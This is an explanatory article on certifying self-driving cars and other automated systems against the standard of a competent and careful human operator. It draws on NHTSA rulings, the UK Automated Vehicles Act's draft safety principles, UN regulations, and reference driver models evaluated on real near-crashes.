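# Certifying machines by equivalence to a competent human operator

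## Licensing people and certifying products

Certification by equivalence to a human operator means approving an automated system because it does a job at least as well as a competent person would. The standard appears in rules and proposals for cars, aircraft and medical software. In June 2026, for example, a United Nations forum adopted a regulation requiring automated driving to "match or exceed that of a competent human driver" (UN News, 2026). Manufacturers must provide evidence from simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. The regulation is not yet in force. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July 2026, and it counts as adopted unless enough countries object within six months.

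A standard of equivalence to a competent human operator combines operator licensing with product certification, which the law has mostly kept separate. Where a machine is dangerous, the state usually checks both the operator and the machine, by separate procedures and often through separate offices. It licenses a person to do the job after an examination and usually some supervised practice. It certifies a product's design based on evidence about how the maker built it and how it behaves.

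In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, sets safety standards for vehicles and handles recalls, while the states license drivers, write traffic law and regulate insurance. A self-driving car is equipment that does the driver's work, so it falls into both areas of regulation. In its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy of September 2016, NHTSA expected that its oversight of such equipment would increasingly include tasks similar to "licensing" a non-human "driver". The policy did not specify those tasks.

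### The parts of an operator licence

Licences to drive, fly and practise medicine take very different amounts of time to earn, but they have much the same parts.

| Part | Car driver (Great Britain) | Private pilot (United States) | Doctor (United Kingdom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and health | Minimum age of 17; reads a number plate from 20 metres | Minimum age of 17; usually holds a medical certificate | Declares any illness that could endanger patients |
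| Knowledge test | Multiple-choice theory test | Written test on weather, navigation and regulations | Written papers at medical school |
| Practical test | Drive on public roads beside an examiner | Flight with an examiner, who also asks questions | Clinical stations, often with actors as patients |
| Supervised practice | Lessons or drives with an experienced licence holder | Hours in the air with an instructor before the test | A first year of hospital work under senior doctors |
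| Limits | A car licence does not cover a heavy lorry | No flying in cloud without a further rating | Consultant posts require specialist registration |
| Renewal | Every three years from the age of 70 | A review flight with an instructor every two years | Revalidation, normally every five years |
| Revocation | A court can disqualify a drunk driver | The aviation regulator can revoke the certificate | A tribunal can strike a doctor off the register |

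The driving test took a century to reach its present form. *How might Driver Licensing and Vehicle Registration evolve* (2022) describes some of the steps. Before written theory tests existed, examiners asked candidates a few questions aloud and then began the drive. More than fifty years ago, researchers proposed the hazard perception test to measure how well candidates spot developing danger, but some countries have only recently made it compulsory. Licence classes also multiplied and now range from 50cc scooters to oversized articulated trucks.

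A driving test covers very little of what a driver may encounter. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024) notes that candidates are tested on only a limited number of road rules and that the examiner judges compliance qualitatively. A forty-minute test may well include no ice, no ambulance and no child running out from behind a van.

Licensing authorities accept such a small sample because the candidate is a person. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, observe that driving tests put little emphasis on common sense or the ability to handle a novel, unstructured situation. Licensing covers these indirectly, through the minimum age, supervised instruction and the examiner's brief look at how the candidate behaves. In their view, this is good enough because we have long experience of human abilities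 and how people mature, and because insurance is compulsory. They add that no comparable test exists for the maturity of a machine's judgement.

Licensing tests leave out many abilities and motives that examiners assume human applicants already have. An eyesight check measures whether a candidate can read a number plate, and the examiner assumes that an adult who can do so will also recognise a cyclist from behind or a fallen tree. The theory paper doesn't ask whether a child may follow a ball into the road. Nobody tests whether a pilot wants to land alive, since the pilot is also on board and fears injury as much as the passengers do. People can also usually tell when they are confused. A driver who cannot make sense of a junction slows down, and a doctor who has never seen a particular rash asks a colleague. A machine may lack these abilities and motives, but whether that undermines a test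 it has passed is a separate and disputed question.

### How regulators approve a product

Product certification begins with written requirements. Cars in the United States must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, of which more than sixty are in force (NHTSA, 2020). By statute, each standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms. Standard No. 208, on protecting occupants, for example, caps the injury measurements, such as chest compression, that a belted crash-test dummy may register in a collision at up to 35 miles per hour. Aviation codes likewise set the loads that a wing must bear, and medical device standards set electrical safety limits for equipment that touches a patient.

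The maker then has to produce evidence that the design meets the requirements. American car manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not approve them before sale. A manufacturer may rely on simulation or engineering analysis rather than run the government's test, provided that it takes reasonable care and has no reason to know that the certificate is false. Most other large car markets use type approval, in which an authority must approve a design before it goes on sale. The UN regulation on automated driving also uses type approval, under a 1958 agreement by which countries recognise one another's approvals. Aircraft makers need a type certificate, and the makers of high-risk medical devices usually have to submit clinical data.

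An aviation authority's pilots fly a new aircraft type before it enters service, while NHTSA mostly tests cars after they go on sale. It buys new cars that the manufacturer has already certified and crashes or brakes them under the published procedure.

Approving a design does little good if later copies differ from it, so regulators also oversee manufacturing. Every American car carries a label by which the manufacturer takes responsibility for that vehicle's compliance. An aircraft factory needs a production approval in addition to the type certificate, and device makers must run a quality system that inspectors can audit. If a defect appears later, the remedy is a recall or, in aviation, an airworthiness directive, which obliges owners to inspect or repair every aircraft of the type. A recall applies to every car with the fault, whereas revoking a licence stops only one driver.

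Licensing a driver also leaves more to judgement than certifying a vehicle does, because a driving examiner forms an opinion. In Chrysler v. Department of Transportation, a 1972 case that NHTSA still cites, a federal court held that compliance with American vehicle standards must be determined by measurement, "without recourse to any subjective determination". To give cars a driving test under that law, a regulator would first have to turn the examiner's opinion into something an instrument can record.

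Each procedure also relies on the other. A driving test assumes a roadworthy car, and many vehicle standards assume a human driver. Standard No. 102, for example, requires a display of the gear positions in the driver's view. According to NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), the display is there because drivers who mistake the gear can cause unintended acceleration and crashes. The display serves no such purpose in a car that only software can drive, and NHTSA proposes to drop the requirement for those vehicles. Dropping a requirement is easier than replacing the driving test, because the vehicle standards contain nothing that checks the skills a licence used to check.

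### Automated driving systems and where they work

NHTSA defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis, even if the system works only under certain conditions. The driving task includes real-time work such as steering, braking and deciding when to change lanes, but not choosing the destination. Cruise control and lane-keeping aids don't qualify, because a human driver still has to watch the road and do the rest of the driving.

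The conditions in which the maker intends a system to work, such as roads, speeds and weather, are called its operational design domain. For a driverless taxi, this might be the mapped streets of one city, at speeds below 45 miles per hour, with no snow on the ground.

An operational design domain resembles the limits on a licence, and a regulator could treat it the same way, but the two differ in who sets them. Authorities fix licence classes in advance and offer the same few to everyone, so a pilot who intends only to cruise must still learn to land. A manufacturer sets the limits of its own system, as narrowly as it likes, and has to show competence only within them. A machine may also have more trouble staying within its limits. A pilot without an instrument rating can see a cloud coming, but Koopman and Wagner list as a basic source of uncertainty about self-driving cars how a car can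 detect that it is leaving its domain when it meets a situation its designers did not foresee.

### Behaviour, harm and legal position

"As good as a competent human driver" can be a claim about behaviour, harm or law, and people who use the phrase often switch between these meanings.

As a claim about behaviour, equivalence means that the machine acts as a competent driver would, giving way to pedestrians, keeping its distance and slowing down outside a school. An observer can check this much as an examiner does. Koopman and Wagner write that people commonly propose a simulated or real road test, perhaps borrowing from the human driving test, as a criterion for putting self-driving cars on the road.

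The claim about harm is that the machine injures and kills no more people than a human driver would. When a car does better than that, engineers call this a positive risk balance. The usual measure is a lower death rate than that of comparable human-driven vehicles. Koopman and Wagner would also count injuries and perhaps property damage, and would check whether the risk has shifted towards pedestrians or cyclists.

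Driving like a competent person and being as safe as human drivers are different properties, and a car can have one without the other. A car that brakes hard for every drifting plastic bag doesn't drive like a competent person, but at low speed on quiet streets it may hurt hardly anyone. Another car could satisfy an examiner on every ordinary trip and still kill more people than human drivers do, because of a fault that occurs once in several million miles and that the examiner would have no way of detecting. Evidence of either property is therefore weak evidence of the other unless someone also shows how the two are linked.

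The claim about legal position is that the machine counts as the driver, pilot or doctor where a statute or regulation refers to one. A lawyer can establish this without anyone measuring how well the machine performs.

### The 2016 letter to Google

The best-known case of a regulator granting the legal position is a letter of 4 February 2016. According to IEEE Spectrum's *A Google Car Can Qualify As A Legal Driver*, NHTSA's chief counsel, Paul Hemmersbaugh, wrote it to Chris Urmson, the head of Google's self-driving car project. Google was designing a car with no steering wheel or pedals, and had asked in November 2015 how it could certify the car under standards that constantly mention a driver.

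Google's request drew on claims of all these kinds, though it asked the agency only to interpret a word. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016) quotes Urmson's letter as saying that automated systems "react faster than human-driven cars" and are never distracted or impaired. The company also believed that its software would consistently make the safest decisions for passengers and other road users.

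Federal regulations defined the driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system". Google suggested that NHTSA could treat references to a driver as meaningless for a car that had none, interpret "driver" as the software, or treat the left front seat as the driver's position, whoever sat there. NHTSA (2016) replied that it would start by treating the software as the driver. It reasoned that, because no occupant could steer the car, the driver was "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

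Headlines overstated what this solved. NHTSA warned in the letter that naming the driver "does not end the inquiry", because Google still had to show that its software met standards written for a vehicle with a human at the controls. The brake standard required a foot control for the service brakes. Reinterpreting "driver" could not remove that requirement, so Google would need an exemption or a change in the rule. Another standard required warning lights to be visible to the driver. NHTSA accepted that they need only be "visible" to the software, but it had no test for this and so could not confirm that the car complied.

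The letter also did not certify any skill. It covered only the design that Google had described, and the agency reserved the right to change its interpretation if new facts emerged. Anthony Foxx, then Secretary of Transportation, called the interpretation significant but said that manufacturers still had to prove compliance with federal safety standards, Insurance Journal reported. The letter interpreted only vehicle standards, so it did not determine who pays a speeding fine. In its policy seven months later, NHTSA suggested that states might wish to treat an automated system as the driver under their traffic laws, but it left the decision to each state.

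In its 2016 letter, NHTSA said that a manufacturer could not validly certify a car unless the agency could verify compliance by its own test procedures. Some of those procedures cannot be run on a car without controls. The test for electronic stability control, for example, uses a machine that turns the steering wheel through a precise manoeuvre. In its 2020 notice, NHTSA called its earlier reading of the statute erroneous and rescinded it. A manufacturer acting in good faith and with reasonable care may now certify such a car even if the agency cannot run the exact test.

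The requirement for a foot brake was still in place after both documents. NHTSA did not propose removing it for vehicles that no human will ever drive until 26 June 2026, a date given in a later notice extending the comment period (NHTSA, 2026). According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, the limits on stopping distance stay. These limits make sure that the car can stop on command. A driving examiner would also want to know whether the software gives the command at the right moment, and the agency is developing separate performance standards for that.

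The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), whose members issue driving licences in the United States and Canada, joined the dispute over vehicle equipment in the proposal. In its *Comments on Modernization of FMVSS No 135 To Accommodate ADS Equipped Vehicles* (2026), it objected that firefighters and police need manual brakes to control a disabled car in an emergency. It also reminded NHTSA that anyone who operates an automated vehicle remotely must hold appropriate driving credentials, wherever they are.

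## Which human the machine must equal

Human drivers differ so much that "as safe as a human driver" does not specify a level of safety. People debating automated vehicles use five comparators, some much harder for a manufacturer to meet than others.

The average driver's crash rate is all the crashes in a country divided by all the miles driven. It includes crashes by people who were drunk, half asleep or reading a message. A competent and careful driver is skilled, sober, attentive and law-abiding, but still has occasional lapses. A stricter candidate is the driver who crashes only when somebody else makes a mistake. An ideally attentive driver never looks away or gets tired, but can still misjudge a gap. The best expert, perhaps an instructor of police drivers, also anticipates other people's mistakes and leaves room for them.

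An invented population shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that careful drivers cover 80 per cent of a country's miles and have 2 crashes per million miles. Distracted, tired or speeding drivers cover 18 per cent of the miles, at 8 crashes per million, and drunk drivers cover the last 2 per cent, at 48. The average is then 0.80 × 2 + 0.18 × 8 + 0.02 × 48, or 4.0 crashes per million miles. Suppose also that one crash per million miles happens to every driver through somebody else's fault, unless the driver is alert enough to avoid it. With invented figures for the remaining comparators, the standards look like this:

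| Comparator | Own fault, per million miles | Others' fault, per million miles | Total the machine must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Competent and careful driver | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Ideally attentive driver | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Driver who never causes a crash by fault | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Best expert | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

A car with 3 crashes per million miles would crash less often than the average driver here, but more often than the people who drive four-fifths of the miles. Drunk drivers raise the average because they drive 2 per cent of the miles but have 24 per cent of the crashes.

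The average also changes for reasons unrelated to machines. If the police halved drunk driving and the reformed drivers became careful ones, the average would fall to about 3.5, and a car that had passed at 3.8 would fail. The careful driver's rate would hardly change. The fault-based comparator is also steadier than the average, but applying it requires assigning blame for every crash.

### How Britain chose its comparator

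The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the public bodies that recommend reforms of the law, spent four years reviewing the rules for automated vehicles and reported in January 2022. They had consulted on three possible standards, under which an automated vehicle would have to:

1. match the safety of a competent and careful human driver;
2. match that of a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault;
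3. be safer, overall, than the average human driver.

In the invented population, these would require rates of 2.0, 1.0 and anything below 4.0. According to the government's later consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), all the respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. The Commissions left the choice to the Secretary of State for Transport, recommending a law that would require the minister to set and publish a standard.

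The government of the day then proposed the first option, in a plan called *Connected and automated mobility 2025*. It wanted self-driving vehicles to meet the standard of behaviour expected of human drivers, "competent and careful". Of those who responded, 56 per cent were in favour and 39 per cent against. Several respondents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one or that meeting it would reduce collisions. Many asked what a competent and careful driver was.

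Parliament put the phrase into the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 with the adjectives reversed and did not define it. Under section 1, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if its maker intends one of its features to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. Section 2 requires the Secretary of State to prepare a statement of the principles for judging whether a vehicle can travel autonomously and safely. The statement must aim to secure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that road safety in Great Britain is better with the vehicles than without them.

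Meeting the second aim also depends on what the vehicle replaces. In the invented population, a driverless taxi with 2 crashes per million miles prevents 2 crashes per million miles if it replaces average drivers. It prevents none if it replaces careful taxi drivers, and it adds some if its passengers would otherwise have taken the train. Testing the car before approval cannot show which of these will happen.

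### The ten draft principles

The government published its draft statement on 17 June 2026. The Act would have allowed a higher standard, but the draft sets equivalence to careful and competent drivers as the minimum. It then lists ten principles, under which a self-driving vehicle should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code, including temporary restrictions such as roadworks;
2. stay under control at all times, even when something unexpected happens;
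3. predict and detect hazards, and respond to them early;
4. adapt its driving to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably and signal its intentions clearly;
6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate rise in risk for any group;
7. interact safely with other road users, especially those most at risk in a collision;
8. interact safely with the emergency services and respond to their instructions;
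9. drive itself only within the limits of its design, and have a strategy for when it may exceed them;
10. suit the particular territory where it will operate.

A driving instructor could give most of this advice to a learner. The sixth principle is different because a car can't improve road safety for all on a single journey, and only a whole fleet's record could show such an improvement. The ninth requires a vehicle to stay within its operational design domain.

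The draft comes closest to identifying its comparator in the small print of the tenth. If a manufacturer uses data about human drivers, the data should come from comparable places and sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow the rules.

The Secretary of State must have "particular regard" to the principles when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle, but they are not a checklist with a pass mark. A regulator might also consult them later when investigating an incident. The draft leaves three matters to other parts of the regulatory system: cyber security, the explainability of the software, and the handover of control to a person in the vehicle.

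Some people had asked for a numerical standard. One suggestion was that automated vehicles should have a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and another was that they should match the safest fixed percentage of human drivers. The government declined for several reasons. Checking that a vehicle met such a standard would take a great deal of driving, and British trials are too small and too local to yield statistically significant results in the short to medium term. The benchmark is also uncertain, because risk varies with the type of road, official figures miss some collisions, and faults in some police forces' data make local comparisons unreliable. Finally, collision figures only become available long after the decision to authorise.

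These are good reasons not to use a number as an entrance test, but weaker reasons not to have one at all, because section 38 of the Act already requires the Secretary of State to assess the fleet's performance every year. Any assessment of whether the fleet is as safe as careful and competent drivers will need a benchmark, and will face the same difficulties with the data.

### What the phrase meant to the public

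Before drafting the principles, the government wanted to know how people understood the words. For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), researchers ran six workshops, one with drivers and one with non-drivers in each of three places: Leicester, Stirling and the area around the Norfolk village of Acle. Participants questioned an expert, sorted cards that described road incidents and discussed what evidence would convince them.

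Participants moderately supported the benchmark, and did so more readily once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's standard. Many found the phrase ambiguous on its own. When asked what it meant, they described conduct, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a speed to suit the conditions, and seldom mentioned casualty figures. People in rural areas talked about speed and poor visibility, and people in cities about pedestrians. Many of the drivers thought most people already drive carefully and competently, but many of the non-drivers, who said they felt unsafe on the roads, did not.

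When participants discussed particular incidents, they often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. So the same people who described the standard as a way of driving tended to treat a crash as a failure to meet it. A regulator that defines the standard as a way of driving should expect complaints from people who judge by outcomes whenever an approved car hits someone, even if no careful driver could have stopped in time.

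Six discussion groups cannot establish what the country thinks, and the researchers recommended testing the wording on a representative sample. They too read the phrase as setting a high standard, and concluded that the criteria should present the benchmark as "only the standard of the very best drivers". In its press release, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), the government promised only something better than the average human driver. In the invented population, the first description of the standard would mean 0.7 crashes per million miles, and the second would allow just under 4.

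The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK, which represents the transport technology industry, supported the draft as "a strong and sensible foundation" in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). MPs have since debated the safety of automated vehicles. After the debate, the Institute of the Motor Industry called for mandatory competence requirements for technicians who work on these vehicles (Salisbury, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, 2026). The government plans to lay the final statement before Parliament in 2027, subject to the outcome of the consultation, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026).

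### The same phrase in the UN rules

The British government cited the UN regulation on automated driving as a reason to keep this comparator. The draft quoted in the consultation paper requires automated driving, "as a general concept", to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The regulation adopted in June is now No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an index of UN documents on vehicle rules. The phrase therefore matters well beyond Britain, and negotiators have spent much of 2026 on guidance on how to interpret it.

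A British proposal of 31 May, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the concept, with allowance for national differences. It recognised two kinds of method. A manufacturer can use a reference driver, such as a set of equations that models the careful human, to test whether that human could have avoided a given crash. Or it can show that the system behaves as careful drivers do.

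At a meeting in Brussels in July, delegates dealt with nearly 60 requests for changes to the guidance, including a fuller version of this passage. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the July draft treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept and a technology-neutral comparator, which presumably means the comparison is the same whatever sensors or software a car uses. Manufacturers may use either type of method or combine them, with no presumption that one is better. If they use data on a population of drivers, they should select, process and interpret it appropriately. Raw accident figures that include drunk drivers would be hard to defend under that wording.

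The guidance is not final. In September the forum's working party on automated vehicles asked for a revised text to go to the forum for consideration in November and for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The version listed for the November session is dated 13 November.

If the July approach survives, two manufacturers could meet the same requirement by comparing their systems with different human drivers. One might calculate how an alert driver would react in a sudden emergency, while the other might demonstrate courteous driving at junctions. An approval authority would have to judge each argument, and under the 1958 agreement other countries would generally have to recognise any approval it granted. This flexibility is useful because a method suited to motorway driving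 may be of little help in assessing a taxi in a city centre. But it also means that aligning with the UN standard has not given Britain a definition of the human driver the machine must equal, since under the UN guidance manufacturers should supply their own and take national circumstances into account.

### Trait, conduct or result

Part of the trouble is that "careful" can describe a person's character, how the person drives on a given occasion, or how seldom the person crashes. These usually go together in people, so we don't need to distinguish them in everyday speech, but a machine can have one without the others.

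As a trait, carefulness is largely self-control. Careful people don't drink before driving, and they put their phones away. A machine cannot drink or tire, so in this sense it is careful even if it drives badly.

That weakens one of the government's arguments. *Automated vehicles* explains that the standard is higher than the average driver's because the average includes people who are impaired, distracted or intoxicated, and that vehicles designed to the standard should therefore improve safety. The reasoning works for humans, and removing those drivers from the invented population halves its crash rate. But we can't infer anything about a machine's other errors, such as failing to recognise a fallen motorcyclist, from the fact that it is never drunk or tired.

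The word "careful" can apply to machines if it describes conduct. An observer can see whether a car slows beside parked vans that hide the pavement without asking whether the car cares. Even sobriety has a rough counterpart, since a well-designed car stops when dirt covers a sensor, much as a careful person stops driving when drowsy. Respondents to the government's 2025 call for evidence listed the ability to detect and respond to faults among the behaviours unique to automated vehicles.

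The British draft relies on the conduct reading, but the Act's phrase, achieving "a level of safety", more naturally means a result. The government connects the two by stating that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as those drivers, and the roads will be safer. It gives no evidence for this. The accident figures it cites come from Waymo, the American driverless taxi company, and compare its cars with human drivers in general. They don't show that a car that behaves well in an assessment will go on to have few crashes.

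The result is also hard to check directly, because official statistics record crashes but not how many miles people drove while sober, attentive and within the law. The careful driver's crash rate, which can simply be chosen for an invented population, therefore has to be estimated for a real one.

### Whether the standard is too low

Some respondents in 2025 thought equivalence to a careful and competent driver was too low a standard. They did not consider it high even for people, and it seemed unambitious for machines that can look in every direction at once. They also feared it would make the public less willing to accept the technology. DG Cities, one of the firms behind the workshops, had found in an earlier survey that raising the standard above careful and competent could significantly increase public support.

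The consultation paper cites research by Waymo in which the company's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The same reduction in the invented population would lower the average from 4.0 to 0.6, below every comparator in the table. A regulator who required only 2.0 would then approve cars with more than three times the crash rate of cars already in service. The government cautions that the findings concern one operator in another country and may not hold for others.

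The government's main reply is that nobody has defined the higher standard. When respondents described a driver who was better than careful and competent, they mostly listed the same behaviours again. Industry respondents called such a standard unrealistic and impossible to measure. The government weakens this reply by conceding that no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged from the responses either. A stricter standard also need not be vaguer. The Law Commissions' second option, a driver who causes no accident by fault, is at least as precise as the first. One workshop participant suggested the advanced driving test, and the others liked the idea.

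A stronger argument is that a standard above the UN's would add requirements for developers, slow authorisation and delay any reduction in deaths the vehicles would bring. One respondent also warned that overcautious cars might provoke other drivers into aggression.

Suppose a fleet would drive 100 million miles a year in place of average drivers, who have 4.0 crashes per million miles. At a rate of 2.0, the fleet would prevent 200 crashes a year. If a regulator requires a rate of 1.2 and the fleet arrives three years late, 600 crashes happen that the original fleet would have prevented. The safer cars then prevent an extra 80 crashes a year, so it takes seven and a half years after their arrival to make up for the delay.

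That sum assumes that manufacturers need the extra three years and would never have improved the cars without the rule. If they would have reached 1.2 soon anyway, the stricter standard leads to more deaths for almost no benefit. If the leading companies can already meet the standard, they lose little time, and the rule mainly keeps out weaker competitors whose cars would still have been safer than the average driver. Which case is closest to the truth depends on how good the next manufacturers' cars are, and Waymo's figures don't measure that.

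## Comparing a car with a calculated driver

A reference driver model uses equations to calculate when a competent and careful driver would notice a danger and how hard that driver would brake. Engineers let the model control a simulated car in a dangerous situation. If the car doesn't crash, they conclude that a competent human could avoid a crash in that situation, and that an automated car should too.

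UN Regulation 157 (2021), which governs automated lane keeping systems, uses this method. These systems drive a car along a motorway lane at up to 130 km/h. According to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024), the regulation was the first for a system that takes over the whole driving task for part of a journey.

### Preventable and unpreventable crashes

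Under the regulation, an active system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". If a lorry swerves into the lane two metres ahead of a fast car, no driver could stop in time, and the system doesn't have to either. The regulation's guidance on which crashes are preventable is based on "the simulated performance of a skilled and attentive human driver".

The guidance covers cut-ins, in which a car from the next lane moves into the space just ahead, and cut-outs, in which the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower or stationary vehicle. It also covers a car ahead that brakes unexpectedly.

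*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers sort cut-ins by whether the reference driver crashes. They first use real traffic data to establish which ranges of speed and distance are reasonably foreseeable. They then draw many combinations from those ranges and simulate each one with the reference driver. Finally, they run the automated system through the same combinations. Any crash that the reference driver avoided counts against the system.

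To simulate thousands of cut-ins, engineers have to reduce each one to a few numbers. The regulation uses the two cars' starting speeds and the other car's sideways speed, and it assumes that the other car neither brakes nor accelerates while changing lanes. De Gelder and Op den Camp tested whether such simplifications affect the results. They took 362 cut-ins that drones had filmed over German motorways and simulated each with ten different starting gaps, using both the recorded movements and simplified ones. The choice of simplification significantly changed which simulations ended in failure, so the same real cut-in can count as preventable or unpreventable depending on how an engineer simplifies it. The size of the effect depended on the driver model and the type of situation.

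### Model 1: a driver with a fixed delay

The regulation contains two independent reference drivers, model 1 and model 2. Both can only brake, not steer. Model 1 comes from Japan, where, according to Wang and colleagues, researchers set its parameters from emergency braking experiments with trained drivers. In a cut-in it works as follows:

1. It ignores the other car as long as that car stays within 0.375 m of the centre of its own lane. This is the "wandering zone", which allows for the way people drift a little as they drive.
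2. Once the other car leaves the zone, model 1 takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
3. It takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
4. It then brakes, but only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed.
5. Its braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s², a hard emergency stop, and stays there.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when another car, travelling at 20 m/s, starts to move in front of it. The gap between them closes at 10 m/s. During the 1.15 seconds before model 1 brakes, the gap shrinks by 11.5 m. It shrinks by another 5.5 m while the braking builds up, which reduces the closing speed to 7.7 m/s. At the full braking rate of 7.6 m/s², the gap shrinks by a further 7.7² ÷ (2 × 7.6), or 3.9 m, before the two speeds match. Model 1 therefore avoids the crash only if the gap was at least 21 m when the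 other car left the wandering zone.

The same sum for other closing speeds gives these limits:

| Closing speed | Before braking | While braking builds | After that | Gap needed | Gap needed with 0.4 s less delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 5.8 m | 2.5 m | 0.5 m | 8.8 m | 6.8 m |
| 10 m/s | 11.5 m | 5.5 m | 3.9 m | 21.0 m | 17.0 m |
| 15 m/s | 17.3 m | 8.5 m | 10.7 m | 36.5 m | 30.5 m |
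| 20 m/s | 23.0 m | 11.5 m | 20.7 m | 55.2 m | 47.2 m |

The last column shows how much the difficulty of the test depends on the reference driver's delay, with a slower driver making it easier to pass. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, model 1 cannot prevent a crash after a cut-in at 19 m, so an automated car may crash there and still pass. A driver who needs 0.4 seconds less could prevent the same crash, so the car would fail.

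De Gelder and Op den Camp describe the delay differently, as 0.6 seconds from the moment the time to collision falls below 2 seconds. With that delay, the limit at 10 m/s would be about 15.5 m.

At closing speeds above about 26 m/s (93 km/h), the two-second rule leaves model 1 too little time to brake, so it crashes however far ahead the other vehicle was. Few cut-ins involve such high closing speeds, but a lorry pulling out of a breakdown lane at walking pace could produce one. A person who had been looking ahead would probably have started braking earlier.

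### Model 2: braking in proportion to the threat

Model 2, also called the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts from the other car's movements whether the two cars are on course to collide, without waiting for the other car to leave a zone.

Model 2 takes its name from fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Model 1 treats a situation as either dangerous or not, whereas model 2 calculates two scores between 0 and 1. The proactive score rises above zero when the car is no longer keeping a defensive distance, and the critical score does so when a crash is imminent. While the critical score is zero, braking increases in proportion to the proactive score, up to a comfortable 4 m/s², so a proactive score of 0.5 produces braking of 2 m/s². Once the critical score rises above zero, braking can reach 6 m/s².

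Model 2's maximum braking is gentler than model 1's, so it has to start braking sooner to avoid the same crash. It resembles a driver who eases off when the car alongside begins to drift, while model 1 resembles one who carries on and then brakes hard. A manufacturer could get different results for the same cut-in depending on which model it used, even though both are supposed to represent a competent and careful human.

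### A test on 38 near-crashes

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared both models with real drivers in dangerous situations. They knew of no earlier study that had applied the models to crashes or near-crashes.

The data came from SHRP2, an American study that put cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. A search of its records found 685 dangerous cut-ins, three of which were crashes. Reviewers examined 209 of the near-crashes and kept 38. They discarded those with poor video or little real danger, and those in which the driver was distracted or steered away instead of braking.

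For each event, the researchers worked out the other car's path by marking its position in the video. They then removed the human's reaction by having the simulated car continue at a constant speed from the moment the real driver began to slow down. Each model took control when its equations required braking, whether before or after the human had braked. The other car kept to its recorded path. With no reaction from the human or a model, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

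| | Human drivers | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events with a reaction | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Median start of braking | – | 0.5 s after the human | 0.7 s before the human |
| Braked while the other car was wholly in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Median position of the other car when braking began | 0.23 m short of the lane line | 0.24 m over the line | 0.30 m short of the line |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

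Model 1 reacted in 34 events and braked later than the human in 27 of them. It did not react in the other four events, none of which ended in a crash. In three of those four, the time to collision was above 2 seconds when the model's delay ended and kept rising afterwards, so the model never braked. In the fourth, the car was already passing the other one.

In all three of model 1's crashes, the other car was moving sideways quickly. Model 1 starts braking 1.15 seconds after the other car leaves the wandering zone, however fast it is moving sideways. In that time, a car drifting at 0.5 m/s moves about 0.6 m, but one drifting at 1.5 m/s moves 1.7 m and may be well into the lane. Olleja and colleagues suggest adding a measure of urgency, such as the other car's sideways speed, because people in other kinds of emergency react sooner when the danger is more pressing.

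Model 2 braked before the human in 28 of the 38 events. In five of them it was more than 2 seconds early, and once it braked for a car two lanes away. It had no crashes, but the researchers doubted that a competent driver would brake for every small movement in the next lane.

Because model 1 crashes where ordinary people did not, a regulator who relied on it would excuse an automated car for crashes that humans avoid. Model 2 may avoid crashes that no human could have avoided, because it slowed down for a harmless drift a few seconds earlier. Relying on it could make the test stricter than the competent and careful standard requires. A car that copied its early braking might also annoy its passengers and surprise the driver behind.

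The human drivers' perfect record should be read with some caution, because the sample contains only events in which the human avoided a crash. Model 1 and model 2 could therefore equal that record but not beat it. Olleja and colleagues consider the resulting bias minimal because crashes were rare in the original search. At that search's rate of three crashes in 685 events, we would expect about 0.2 crashes among 38 drivers, so selection alone is unlikely to explain model 1's three crashes. But 38 events is a small sample, and the researchers recommend testing such models on actual crashes as well, to find the limits of what people can do.

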